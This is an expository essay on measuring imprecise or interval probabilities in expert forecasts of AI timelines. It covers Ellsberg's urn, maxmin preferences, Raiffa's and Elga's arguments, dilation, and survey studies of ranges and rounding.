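# Eliciting interval beliefs about AI timelines: mixing bets, scoring rules and expert surveys

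## Three kinds of spread in a forecast

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as doing virtually every task better than the best human experts. Researchers usually collect these forecasts by asking people who work on AI for the probability that the milestone arrives by a given date, or for the date by which it arrives with a given probability. The answers are hard to interpret because there are no past cases of the event from which to work out the right number, and because the person answering may not have one definite number in mind. Economists and philosophers have debated that second possibility for decades, mostly using examples about drawing coloured balls from urns.

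An expert who answers "40% by 2040" is giving the probability that the milestone arrives by the end of 2040. The answer doesn't show how likely the expert thinks arrival is by 2030 or 2070, how settled the 40% is, or whether the expert's colleagues would give a similar number. People confuse these three things because they use the word "uncertainty" for all of them.

An expert has a *point credence* if they assign one probability to the event and base every choice that depends on the event on that number. The expert need not be confident in the ordinary sense, since that probability can be 50%.

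### Spread over years

A *timeline distribution* gives one person's probability, for each year, that the milestone will have arrived by then. Our expert might give 10% by 2030, 25% by 2035, 40% by 2040, 60% by 2060 and 80% by 2100, leaving 20% for later dates and for never. This distribution is very wide, with the middle half of the probability stretching from 2035 to late in the century. Yet the expert still holds a point credence, a single exact probability, for every date on the curve. Similarly, a roulette ball may land in any of several dozen pockets, and everyone knows the chance of each.

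Forecasters often compress a whole distribution into one year, which loses much of the information. Many readers took the title of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), as a prediction that it would arrive in 2027. Later in 2025 they added a note to prevent this misunderstanding. At publication, 2027 had been their most likely single year, while their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds of arrival, were somewhat later. These are consistent because the most likely single year may hold only, say, 15% of the probability.

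### A range for one year

When the year is fixed at 2040, the expert may find that 40% has no better support than 25% or 60%, and may be unwilling to stake much on any of them. A *belief interval*, written [a, b], is the range of probabilities for one event that a person treats as relevant when deciding. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty that the person does not reduce to one probability, and it is present whenever the interval contains more than one probability. Both definitions follow *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets*, by the economist Schmidt (2019).

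The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) motivates such ranges by asking how strongly one should believe that the Earth's average surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080, a forecast much like an AI timeline. A credence of 0.75 might seem reasonable, but there is no obvious reason to choose it over 0.75001 or 0.7497. Many sensible people also couldn't say whether the rise is more or less likely than getting at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin, which has a probability of exactly 0.75. A theory that gives everyone a point credence implies that they do have an answer.

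A range for one year and a spread over years are independent. The expert above had a wide distribution and no range. Another expert might think that the milestone depends entirely on one project, due to finish in 2039, which will either reach it or make it permanently unreachable. That forecast has hardly any spread over years. But if this expert can only place the project's chance of success somewhere from 10% to 70%, the belief interval for 2040 is [10%, 70%].

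An interval such as "10% to 70%" might also reflect poor introspection, where an expert has a definite degree of belief but is bad at identifying it. Or the expert may have no definite degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes these cases, which can lead to different choices. If the expert acts on a single degree of belief, even without being able to report it, some probability inside the range will fit all of the expert's choices, but there may be no such probability if the belief itself is unsettled.

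### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg, an American decision theorist, gave the best-known example of choices that fit no single probability. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) argues against the theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms imply that a rational person acts as if every event had one probability. His example uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Schmidt later used a laboratory version with 30 blue balls and 60 red ones, where anywhere from 0 to 60 of the red balls have dots.

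Somebody draws one ball, and you may bet that it is blue or that it is dotted, for the same prize. Many people pick blue because its chance is known to be one third. Next you may bet that the ball is *not* blue or that it is *not* dotted. Many of the same people now pick "not blue", which has a known chance of two thirds.

Each choice looks reasonable, but no probability p of a dotted ball fits both. If a person simply wants the better chance of the prize, preferring blue to dotted implies that they think p is below 1/3, while preferring "not blue" to "not dotted" implies that they think 2/3 is greater than 1 − p, which puts p above 1/3. The contradiction remains even if p is a rough guess, because a rough guess is also either below 1/3, above it or exactly on it, and at exactly 1/3 the person should be indifferent both times. Ellsberg concluded that nobody could infer meaningful probabilities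 from such choices, even approximately.

The pattern is called *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for bets with known chances over bets with unclear ones. It need not be a mistake. Savage broke his own axioms when he faced choices of this kind and stood by his answer on reflection, although the economist Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms.

Ambiguity aversion is common but not universal. In *Randomize at your own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021) gave 84 people one choice each. They could bet on a colour to win €10 from a bag known to hold one red and one blue chip, or bet on the same colour to win €10.20 from a bag of two chips whose colours they did not know. Each person picked the colour, so they had no reason to fear that the unknown bag was stacked against it. About half chose the known bag, even though its prize was 20 cents smaller. The others may have been indifferent to ambiguity,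 fond of it, or too weakly averse to give up the extra 20 cents.

Another explanation of the urn choices doesn't need probability ranges. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Al-Najjar and Weinstein argued in 2009 that people carry over a habit of suspicion from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet probably knows more than the person who takes it. A suspicious bettor could then choose as Ellsberg described even with precise probabilities. The suspicion seems far-fetched for an urn in a laboratory, but it would be less so for an academic whom an AI company invited to bet on the company's own progress.

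### Choosing by the worst case

If a person has a range and no single number, something else must determine the choice. The simplest rule is *maxmin preferences*: work out the expected utility of each option at every probability in the belief interval, keep the lowest figure, and choose the option whose lowest figure is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave the rule its foundations, in a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. Their explanation of the urn is that people have too little information to settle on one probability, so they consider a set of them and, being averse to uncertainty, judge each bet by the worst member. For a single event with belief interval [a, b], the value of a bet l is

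U(l) = min over p in [a, b] of E_p[u(l)]

where u(l) is the utility of what the bet pays and E_p is the average of that utility when the event has probability p. In Schmidt's urn the belief interval for a dotted ball could be as wide as [0, 2/3]. If winning has utility 1 and losing 0, the four bets come out as follows.

| The bet wins if the ball is | Chance of winning | Value under maxmin |
|---|---|---|
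| blue | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| dotted | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| not blue | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| not dotted | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |

The person prefers betting on blue to betting on dotted, and prefers betting on "not blue" to betting on "not dotted", as in Ellsberg's pattern. The worst case for a bet on dotted is an urn with no dotted balls, and the worst case for a bet against dotted is an urn with 60, so the person uses a different probability of drawing a dotted ball for each bet. An interval much narrower than [0, 2/3] produces the same choices, as long as 1/3 lies strictly inside it.

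In general, a maxmin bettor with belief interval [a, b] values a bet on the event at a and a bet against it at 1 − b. The two values add up to 1 − (b − a), where b − a is the length of the interval, so they add up to 1 only if the bettor has a point credence.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences have the maxmin form if and only if they satisfy five conditions. Most are familiar from ordinary expected utility theory. The condition that introduces ambiguity aversion is that a person who is indifferent between two bets likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either. For example, if an urn holds red and black balls in unknown proportion and a fair coin decides which colour to bet on, the chance of winning is one half whatever the urn holds, so the coin removes the ambiguity. Mixing bets, in which a person divides lottery tickets between an event and its complement,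 use this effect. The theorem also shows that the set of probabilities is unique, unless the person is indifferent between all options. An observer who saw enough of a maxmin bettor's choices could therefore, in principle, work out the bettor's belief interval.

Maxmin is an extreme rule that few people are likely to follow exactly. Ellsberg described a milder tendency to act as if the worst case were somewhat more likely than one's best estimate suggests, without actually expecting it. In his 1961 article, he proposed judging an option by a weighted average of its value at the best estimate and its value in the worst case.

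### Differences between people

The kinds of spread described so far occur within one person's beliefs. *Disagreement* is a difference between people's answers to the same question, and it can exist even when each person has a point credence. Pooling the answers, as surveys of AI researchers routinely do, makes disagreement hard to see.

A published range can be equally unclear. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted "a 35-65% chance" that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The post has six authors. The range could mean that their point credences run from 35% to 65%, or that each of them holds the whole range.

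A change of mind also doesn't show that someone held a range of credences, since a person with a point credence would revise it too when evidence came in. One of the six, Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier given a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would exist before 2029. By November all six thought it likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Lifland and colleagues credit the revision mainly to a new report on how fast AI research was speeding up.

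### Three panels with the same average

Three hypothetical panels of 100 experts are asked for the probability that the milestone arrives by 2040, and each panel's average answer is 40%. On the agreed panel, every expert has a point credence of 40%. On the split panel, 50 experts have a point credence of 10% and 50 have one of 70%. On the unsure panel, every expert holds the belief interval [10%, 70%] and reports the midpoint when pressed for one number.

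Reading the individual answers would reveal the split panel, but it would not distinguish the agreed panel from the unsure one, because all 200 experts on those two panels wrote "40%".

We could separate them by offering each expert two choices. The first is between $100 if the milestone arrives by 2040 and a lottery ticket with a 35% chance of $100. The second is between $100 if the milestone does not arrive by 2040 and a ticket with a 55% chance of $100. (We ignore for now that nobody can settle the bets for years.) If the unsure experts have maxmin preferences, they value the bet on arrival like a 10% chance of $100 and the bet against it like a 30% chance, so they take the lottery ticket both times.

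| Panel | Beliefs about 2040 | Average answer | Experts who bet on arrival | Experts who bet against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | all at 40% | 40% | 100 | 100 |
| Split | 50 at 10%, 50 at 70% | 40% | 50 | 50 |
| Unsure | all hold [10%, 70%] | 40% | 0 | 0 |

An expert with a point credence would not refuse both bets, because refusing the bet on arrival requires a probability of 35% or less, and refusing the bet against it requires 45% or more. This is the same contradiction as Ellsberg's, with a date in place of the dots. The unsure experts would refuse both bets even if they were less cautious than maxmin assumes. For example, if they gave equal weight to the midpoint and the worst case, they would value the bets at 25% and 45%, which is still too low to accept either. But the method does depend on some aversion to ambiguity, since experts who hold a wide range and always bet by its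 midpoint would choose exactly as the agreed panel does. The results of Baillon and colleagues suggest that such people may not be rare.

The three panels can also call for different decisions, though a government that had only the average would treat them alike. Suppose a precaution costs 50 units and prevents a loss of 100 if the milestone arrives by 2040. The agreed panel would expect to lose 40 without the precaution, so they would not buy it. The unsure panel, judging by the worst case, would expect to lose 70 and would buy it. Half of the split panel would buy it and half would not, and a government would want to know what each half had seen that the other had not.

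Views differ on which of these panels real AI experts resemble. One view is that a single probability distribution is enough because, however wide it is, it already contains all the uncertainty that should affect a decision. Another is that experts facing a question with so little precedent hold ranges of probability, and that forcing them to give a single number misrepresents what they believe. A third is that the spread in timeline answers comes mostly from disagreement between people and from the wording of the questions.

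## The view that one probability distribution is enough

People who think one distribution is enough hold that any further doubt an expert has should change its shape, so the expert doesn't need to give a second kind of number.

The view rests on a theory Savage published in 1954 about choices between acts, where an act is anything whose result depends on how the world turns out. He proved that if a person's preferences satisfy his axioms, there is exactly one probability for each event, together with a utility for each outcome, such that the person always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. For example, an expert who cares only about expected dollars and whose probability for arrival by 2040 is 40% would accept a bet that wins $100 if arrival happens by 2040 and loses $50 otherwise, because the bet is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 50 = $10.

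A choice between bets can reveal the expert's 40% even if the expert would have answered "I have no idea" to a survey. Suppose you offer either $100 if the milestone arrives by 2040 or a lottery ticket for $100, and gradually raise the ticket's chance of winning from zero. The expert starts by betting on arrival and eventually switches to the ticket. The ticket's chance of winning at the switch is the expert's probability of arrival. If you repeat the exercise with a bet against arrival, the expert should switch at 60%. An expert whose two switching points don't add up to 100% has violated Savage's axioms.

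Many people's choices in Ellsberg's urn violate what economists call the sure-thing principle, the axiom that if two acts have the same result in some case, that case shouldn't affect the choice between them. In Schmidt's version, the balls are blue, dotted red or plain red. If the ball is plain red, bets on blue and on dotted both lose, while bets on "not dotted" and on "not blue" both win. Under the principle, plain red therefore shouldn't affect the choice within either pair, and without it both pairs are a choice between blue and dotted. Someone who prefers blue to dotted should then prefer "not dotted" to "not blue", but many people prefer "not blue". They can answer that plain red does matter because the plain and dotted balls together number exactly 60, so the chance of "not blue" is known.

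### Raiffa's coin

Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, replied to Ellsberg in 1961 with an argument that Baillon and colleagues restate for their own two bags, the known and the unknown. Suppose you would rather bet on the known bag, whichever colour you have to bet on. Raiffa advises tossing a fair coin and betting on the unknown bag instead, on red if the coin lands heads and blue if it lands tails. Whichever colour is drawn, there is an even chance that you bet on it. You therefore have an even chance of €10.20 whatever the bag holds, which is better than the even chance of €10 from the known bag.

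If the coin lands heads, you have to bet on red from the unknown bag, which you didn't want to do at the start. But you learned nothing about the bag from the toss. If the plan was good before the toss, it should still be good afterward, and the unknown bag was never worse than the known one.

The coin also creates a problem for the unsure experts, who preferred the 35% ticket to a bet on arrival and the 55% ticket to a bet against it. If a coin toss decides which of these two choices counts, taking the ticket both times gives an expert a 45% chance of the $100, while taking the bet both times gives a 50% chance, whether or not the milestone arrives.

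The weak point in Raiffa's argument is that it treats tossing the coin before the chip is drawn and tossing it afterwards as the same gamble. If you toss after the draw, you face an even chance whichever colour came out. If you toss first, you hold an ordinary bet on one colour from a bag you know nothing about when the chip is drawn. Baillon and colleagues point out that a person who is strictly averse to ambiguity could accept that the two gambles are the same, or could insist that a coin toss between two disliked bets is no better than the bets themselves, but can't consistently do both. They also cite theoretical work by Saito and by Ke and Zhang in which a coin gives no protection if somebody fills the bag after the coin lands. The people in Baillon and colleagues' experiment did not seem to toss coins in their heads.

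This reply is stronger for AI timelines than for urns, because a coin that an expert tosses today will land years before anyone can settle a bet about 2040, and much of what will decide that bet hasn't happened yet.

### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2010) argues that a perfectly rational person couldn't have a range of probabilities for an event, even when a range looks like the only sensible answer. In his example, a stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It seems natural to give a range, such as 10% to 80%, for the probability that the next object is toothpaste. Elga objects that there is no acceptable rule for acting on such a range.

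He considers two bets on some claim H:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Suppose someone offers you Bet A and, once you have decided, Bet B. You know in advance that both are coming, you learn nothing about H in between, and you care only about money. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both is a mistake. Someone with a point credence never refuses both, because Bet A is attractive at any probability of H below 60% and Bet B at any probability above 40%. But someone with the range [10%, 80%] who judges each bet separately by its lowest expected value across that range values Bet A at −$5 and Bet B at −$7.50, so they refuse both and miss the guaranteed $5.

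Elga considers three rules that might make it reasonable to hold a range of probabilities. You could bet by the midpoint, but then you would value a $100 ticket on toothpaste at exactly $45, and if the evidence is too vague to settle a probability, it is odd that it should settle a price. You could let each choice narrow the range, so that refusing Bet A leaves you with [60%, 80%] and makes Bet B attractive. By the same logic, though, putting on a rain poncho should make you more confident that it will rain. Or you could refuse Bet A while planning to accept Bet B, but he thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is about as plausible as a superstition. He imagines Sally, who is offered Bet B once after refusing Bet A and once on its own. The bet pays the same both times and her beliefs are the same, so she has no reason to treat it differently.

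Two years later he withdrew part of the argument. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, credits Sahlin and Weirich with showing that a maxmin bettor who looks ahead would not refuse both bets. Suppose your range is [10%, 80%] and you first work out what you would do when offered Bet B. If you had accepted Bet A, refusing Bet B would leave you with a worst case of −$5, while accepting it would guarantee you $5, so you would accept. If you had refused Bet A, you would also refuse Bet B and end up with nothing. You therefore accept both bets.

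Maxmin bettors who look ahead will sometimes pay to avoid learning something relevant. Suppose an expert's range for arrival by 2040 is [10%, 70%]. A coin has been tossed but is still covered, and the expert holds a ticket that pays $100 on heads and arrival, or on tails and no arrival. If the expert agrees with Raiffa that the unseen coin removes the ambiguity, the ticket is worth $50. The expert can also swap it for $40 at any time. If the coin shows heads, the ticket becomes a bet on arrival, worth $10 in the worst case. If it shows tails, the ticket becomes a bet against arrival, worth $30 in the worst case. The expert would swap in both cases, so looking at the coin turns $50 into $40, and the expert would pay up to $10 not to look. A person with a point credence never pays to avoid information in this way.

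This shows that giving up point credences has greater drawbacks than it first appears to. I don't think it refutes the case for ranges, though, since people do sometimes prefer not to know.

Elga's conclusion is also limited to perfectly rational agents. He notes that Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory can be read as an account of how less than ideal people should choose, in which case his argument doesn't apply to it. So the argument doesn't show whether AI researchers actually hold ranges. Elga also allows that people with the same evidence may reasonably hold different probabilities, as long as each person has just one.

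### Doubt about the probability itself

Experts do say things like "somewhere between 20% and 60%". Defenders of point credences take this as doubt about which probability is right, and they think the expert should average it out. Suppose an expert thinks that arrival by 2040 has a 60% chance if current training methods keep working and a 20% chance if they stall, and finds the two equally likely. The chance of winning a bet on arrival is

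½ × 20% + ½ × 60% = 40%

and the expert should bet at 40%. The bet pays according to whether the milestone arrives, and a 40% chance built from two layers of doubt wins exactly as often as a 40% chance built from one.

The expert's doubt still affects how the 40% is likely to change. If it becomes clear next year whether the methods have stalled, this expert will move to 20% or 60%, while a colleague whose 40% doesn't depend on that question may stay at 40%. A credence is *resilient* if new evidence would change it only a little. An expert who reports "40%, but I expect to be at 20% or 60% in a year" gives more information than one who reports "20% to 60%", which leaves the reader to guess how much weight each figure gets.

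Resilience can also change a decision, even when the calculation uses only single probabilities. At the agreed panel's 40%, the government would not spend 50 units on the precaution against a loss of 100, because going without it costs only 40 on average. Now suppose the government can wait a year, the precaution will still work, and the probability will by then have moved to either 60% or 20%, with equal chance. It would buy at 60% and go without at 20%, for an average loss of ½ × 50 + ½ × 20 = 35. Waiting is therefore worth 5 units, but it would be worth nothing if the probability were certain to stay at 40%.

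One objection is that the expert may have no weights to average with. If the chance that training methods stall could be anything from 30% to 70%, the average could be anything from 48% down to 32%, so the expert still has a range. Defenders reply that the expert has to act, and will therefore act on some weight. But acting doesn't require settling on a weight, because a maxmin bettor can choose the option with the best worst-case expected payoff across the range.

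Low resilience is also not quite what people mean when they give a range. One of Elga's own examples is whether the number of humans born in 1984 was even. Hardly anyone has evidence about this, but 50% is clearly the right answer. That credence has almost no resilience, since an exact count would move it to 0% or 100%, but nobody feels the need to replace it with a range. A defender could measure resilience only against evidence about the underlying chance, not evidence about the outcome itself. This works for coins and urns but is harder to apply to an event that will happen at most once.

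### Wide timelines without ranges

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes forecasts that fit this view closely. In the group's *AI Futures Model*, posted on 31 December 2025, Eli Lifland forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", meaning AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. Lifland gave it a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. He assigned a single probability to each date, even though the dates span nearly six decades.

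Lifland dealt with doubts about the forecast by changing the distribution. The group's computer model, run with Lifland's settings, put the median in late 2030 and the 90% date at 2062. He moved the median later, mainly to allow for unknown flaws in the model and possible shortages of training data, and moved the 90% date later too. Kokotajlo kept the model's median and widened the distribution in both directions. He gave a 9% chance to "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything, still not existing in 2050.

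The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives two forecasters' median dates for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was December 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. The post also lists their earlier medians, which moved a great deal. Kokotajlo's was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, before it moved later again. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then rose to 2035 within seven months.

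Forecasts kept changing in 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The group's forecasts shortened sharply again in November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes that he used to think superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away, but now expects AI that matches the best experts in every field by 2030. Most of that change came in three months. A defender of point credences would say that all these forecasts had low resilience.

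Kokotajlo also said what evidence would change his forecast, which is how this view would have forecasters report their doubts. He would shorten his timelines if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and lengthen them if it only doubled. His remark that he had private information pointing to shorter timelines, and expected his next update to go in that direction, fits this view less well. A forecaster with a point credence can expect to change it, but the possible moves up and down, weighted by their probabilities, have to cancel out. If they don't, the forecaster should already have changed the credence, and shouldn't bet at the published number.

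The single probabilities in these forecasts are also weaker evidence of precise beliefs than they seem, because anyone who draws a timeline curve has to put one probability at each date, even if they hold a range. To find out whether Lifland holds a range for 2032, we would need to know which bets he would accept on each side.

Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discussed the chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, puts Erdil at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%. If they treated these probabilities as betting odds, they could make a bet that both expected to profit from. For example, if Erdil sold Kokotajlo a ticket for $35 that pays $100 if the explosion happens, Erdil would expect to gain $15 and Kokotajlo would expect to gain more than that.

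In the conversation itself, Erdil said "10-20%", and he was talking about a slightly different event, a runaway acceleration of AI software progress over the next three years. If the range was a loose way of giving one number, say 15%, he should be willing to buy a $100 ticket at $12 and to sell one at $18. If it was a belief interval and he judges by the worst case, he would do neither, because he would value the ticket at $10 when buying and $20 when selling. He would sell at $35 in either case, so we can't tell from the trade with Kokotajlo which he meant.

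### What the view predicts

An expert with a point credence should take one side of a bet at almost any odds. For example, an expert who assigns a 40% probability to arrival by 2040 should bet on it if the odds imply a probability below 40%, and against it if they imply a probability above 40%.

| Pays on arrival | Pays on no arrival | Value of betting on arrival | Value of betting against | Choice |
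|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90 | $10 | $36 | $6 | on arrival |
| $70 | $30 | $28 | $18 | on arrival |
| $60 | $40 | $24 | $24 | either |
| $50 | $50 | $20 | $30 | against |
| $20 | $80 | $8 | $48 | against |

The expert switches sides once, when the odds match the 40% probability. Dividing the stake between the two sides never helps, because a divided stake is worth a weighted average of what the whole stake would be worth on each side, and that average can't exceed the higher value. On the split panel, half the experts would switch at 10% and the other half at 70%, but each would still switch only once.

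A single switch isn't enough to confirm the view, though. A maxmin expert with the range [10%, 70%] who had to put the whole stake on one side would also switch once, when the payments were $75 on arrival and $25 on no arrival. The two kinds of expert behave differently only if they are free to divide the stake. An expert with a point credence might then divide it at the switching point, where the division doesn't affect the expected payment, but would have no reason to at any other odds.

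## The view that experts hold ranges of probability

People who think that experts hold ranges of probability accept that any expert will name a single number if pressed hard enough, but they doubt that this number describes what the expert believed before being asked. Some also argue that an expert with little or conflicting evidence shouldn't have a single number.

Suppose an expert has two ways of estimating the chance that the milestone arrives by 2040. The expert gets 70% by extending recent trends in AI performance and 10% from the record of past predictions about ambitious technologies. The combined estimate is 40% if the two methods get equal weight, but 28% if the trends get 30% of the weight and 52% if they get 70%. If the evidence doesn't determine the weights, an expert who reports 40% is claiming more than the evidence supports.

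The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that a person could decline to give a number after clear and cool reflection, because any number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". Elga quotes Levi but argues the opposite. Another philosopher, James Joyce, called ranges of probability "the proper response to unspecific evidence". In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, learning that a coin lands heads two thirds of the time is specific evidence, while learning only that it lands heads at least two thirds of the time is unspecific.

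The encyclopedia also distinguishes how much evidence there is from how evenly it is balanced. Two experts may both answer 50%, one after years of studying arguments on both sides and the other after hearing almost nothing. A defender of point credences would say that the first expert's 50% is more resilient, meaning that new evidence is likely to move it less. But estimating how far a credence is likely to move requires probabilities for the evidence that might turn up, and the second expert may have no basis for those either.

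Both sides treat exact probabilities as an ideal. Defenders of point credences think people lack them because they can't calculate or introspect well enough. Defenders of ranges think that even a person with unlimited powers of calculation would need the right kind of evidence to have them, such as knowledge of a coin's bias. The encyclopedia quotes Mark Kaplan, who says that someone who assigns an exact probability to every hypothesis is "not giving evidence its due".

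Kaplan also distinguishes being undecided from being indifferent. Suppose an expert can choose between $100 if the milestone arrives by 2040 and a lottery ticket with a 40% chance of $100. An expert with a point credence of 40% is indifferent, so they will prefer the bet on arrival if its prize rises to $101. An undecided expert can't compare the two options, and may still be unable to choose after the extra dollar. Maxmin bettors are never undecided in this sense, because their rule ranks every pair of options.

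An expert who can't justify 40% over 41% will probably also struggle to justify a range that starts at 10% over one that starts at 11%. The choice matters a lot for maxmin bettors, because moving the lower end from 10% to 15% changes the value of a bet on arrival as much as moving a point credence from 40% to 45%. Still, giving a range lets an expert report that the evidence doesn't single out one number inside it, which they can't do by answering only "40%".

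### Learning something and becoming less certain

The main objection to ranges is that new evidence can widen them whatever it turns out to be. Suppose an expert has a point credence of 40% for arrival by 2040. A leading AI company will decide next month whether to stop publishing its research, and the expert thinks it equally likely to stop or continue. It might stop because it is far ahead or because it is stuck. If stopping is a sign of being ahead, it raises the probability of arrival by 2040 to 60%, and continuing lowers it to 20%. If stopping is a sign of being stuck, the two figures swap. An expert who has no idea how to weigh these interpretations will move from 40% to the range [20%, 60%] after either decision.

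This is called *dilation*. Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation* defines it as a case where every possible result of some experiment would give a person a wider interval for an event, one that contains the original interval. The expert with the covered coin also faced dilation. Seeing heads would have widened an exact 50% chance of winning to [10%, 70%], and seeing tails would have widened it to [30%, 90%].

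Critics find this absurd. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, a person who maximises expected utility should expect to benefit from free information. Someone whose range dilates may want to pay to avoid that information. Some critics reject ranges altogether for this reason.

Pedersen and Wheeler reply that dilation requires the evidence to leave open some connection between the two events. They measure the connection between events E and F under a probability p by

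S = p(E and F) / (p(E) × p(F))

which equals 1 if the events are independent. For arrival and silence, S is 1.5 if silence means that the company is ahead and 0.5 if it means that the company is stuck. If the expert knew that the decision had nothing to do with progress, S would be 1 and the 40% would stay where it was. The range widens because the news matters and the expert doesn't know in which direction.

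That makes dilation much less mysterious, but a cautious bettor is still worse off because of it. The philosopher Henry Kyburg avoided dilation by always using the most precise estimate available, which in this example would presumably mean staying at 40% and ignoring the company's decision. Pedersen and Wheeler note that his policy conflicts with the standard rule for updating on evidence. Because of dilation, experts' ranges won't necessarily narrow steadily over repeated surveys as evidence comes in.

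### Surveys that accept a range

The philosophers mostly write about what people should believe. Economists have tested whether people give ranges when a survey allows it, but they asked about events other than AI.

Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, asked older Americans without dementia for the percent chance that they would develop it. They added the question to the 2016 round of the Health and Retirement Study, a large national survey that normally asks for one number. When people gave a number, the interviewer asked whether it was exact or rounded. Those who said they had rounded could then give a more exact number or a range.

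By this measure, 47% of the respondents had a range and 49% had a single probability. Only about 6% had offered a range before the follow-up questions. The ranges seem to reflect, at least partly, missing information. When the economists also asked about buying long-term care insurance or entering a nursing home, people gave far fewer ranges if they were told to suppose they knew whether they would develop dementia. The ranges don't seem to come from confusion about probability, since more educated people were more likely to give them and there was no clear relationship with cognitive ability.

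However, about 30% of the people who gave a range gave one that didn't contain their first answer. The follow-up questions may have made them reconsider, in which case the survey was changing the beliefs it was supposed to measure.

Bachmann, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty is More Than Risk*, let respondents give a range from the start. Every quarter from 2013 to 2017, they asked managers of German manufacturing firms for the probability that sales would increase in that quarter. The managers could enter one probability, enter a lower and an upper one, or choose "don't know". Bachmann and colleagues (2022) later explained that they had picked an event that either happens or doesn't because a manager with beliefs of the kind Savage described would have to average out any doubts about its probability and report one number.

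| | Dementia study | German firms |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,255 people aged 50 or over | 569 firms, 4,646 answers |
| Event | developing dementia at any later time | higher sales this quarter |
| When people could give a range | mostly after follow-up questions | from the start |
| Share of answers that were ranges | 47% | 23% |
| Typical width of a range | 20 points (median) | 17 points (mean) |

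The managers' share rises to 28% if we leave out answers of 0% and 100%. Most firms used ranges occasionally. Of the 422 firms that answered at least five times, 76% gave a range at least once. In a separate survey in 2018, nearly two thirds of firms said they would choose a range when they expected an unusual quarter. This fits their earlier answers, in which ranges became much more common in the first half of 2015, during the Greek debt crisis. Firms that often gave ranges were about as likely as the others to use statistical analysis in their planning.

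In *Discussion of "Uncertainty is More Than Risk"*, however, the economist Andreas Fuster (2022) thought that surveys don't lose much by asking for single probabilities. Most managers were content to give one, and the midpoints of the ranges were about as badly calibrated as the single numbers, meaning that they differed about as much from how often sales really rose. He also thought firms switched between the two kinds of answer more or less at random. That goes a little too far, since firms that had just given a range gave one again the next quarter 45% of the time, while firms that had just given a single number gave a range 19% of the time.

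Fuster allowed that the result might be different for distant or abstract events. Managers think about next quarter's sales all the time, while the dementia question was less familiar, and ranges made up twice the share of answers to it. AI timelines are distant and abstract, so the share of AI experts who hold ranges might be closer to a half than to a quarter. But many of those experts are used to stating probabilities, which could lower the share.

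### What rounding reveals

If a survey accepts only single numbers, rounding might still show who has a vague belief. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, found strong evidence that people in the Health and Retirement Study rounded their answers, some much more than others. They proposed inferring how each person rounds from their answers to many questions, then treating each answer as an interval. For example, if an expert answers every question in multiples of 10, "40%" could mean anything from 35% to 45%.

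That interval describes what a researcher can infer from the answer, and it may differ greatly from the expert's belief interval. The expert might have had exactly 38% in mind, or might hold a range from 10% to 70% and have picked a round number near the middle. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari found in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* that about half of respondents rounded less near 0% and 100% than in the middle of the scale. So an AI expert's "3%" may be a more exact report than the same expert's "40%".

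Some researchers have suspected that "50%" often means "I don't know". *Capturing richer information* points out that a range can distinguish a person with no idea from one who has thought about the question and settled on the midpoint, which a single number can't do. The dementia study gave little support to the suspicion. Of the people who first answered 50%, 48% went on to give a range, compared with 54% of those whose first answer was neither 0% nor 50%. The median range was 20 points wide in both groups.

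People don't usually give uncertainty as their main reason for rounding either. Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and rounding in expectation surveys*, used a German survey that asked households to give probabilities for different rates of inflation, and then asked those who had given round numbers what their main reason was. Of the 2,174 households that answered, 41% said the round numbers were their actual expectations, 24% said they wanted to simplify, and 14% said they were uncertain.

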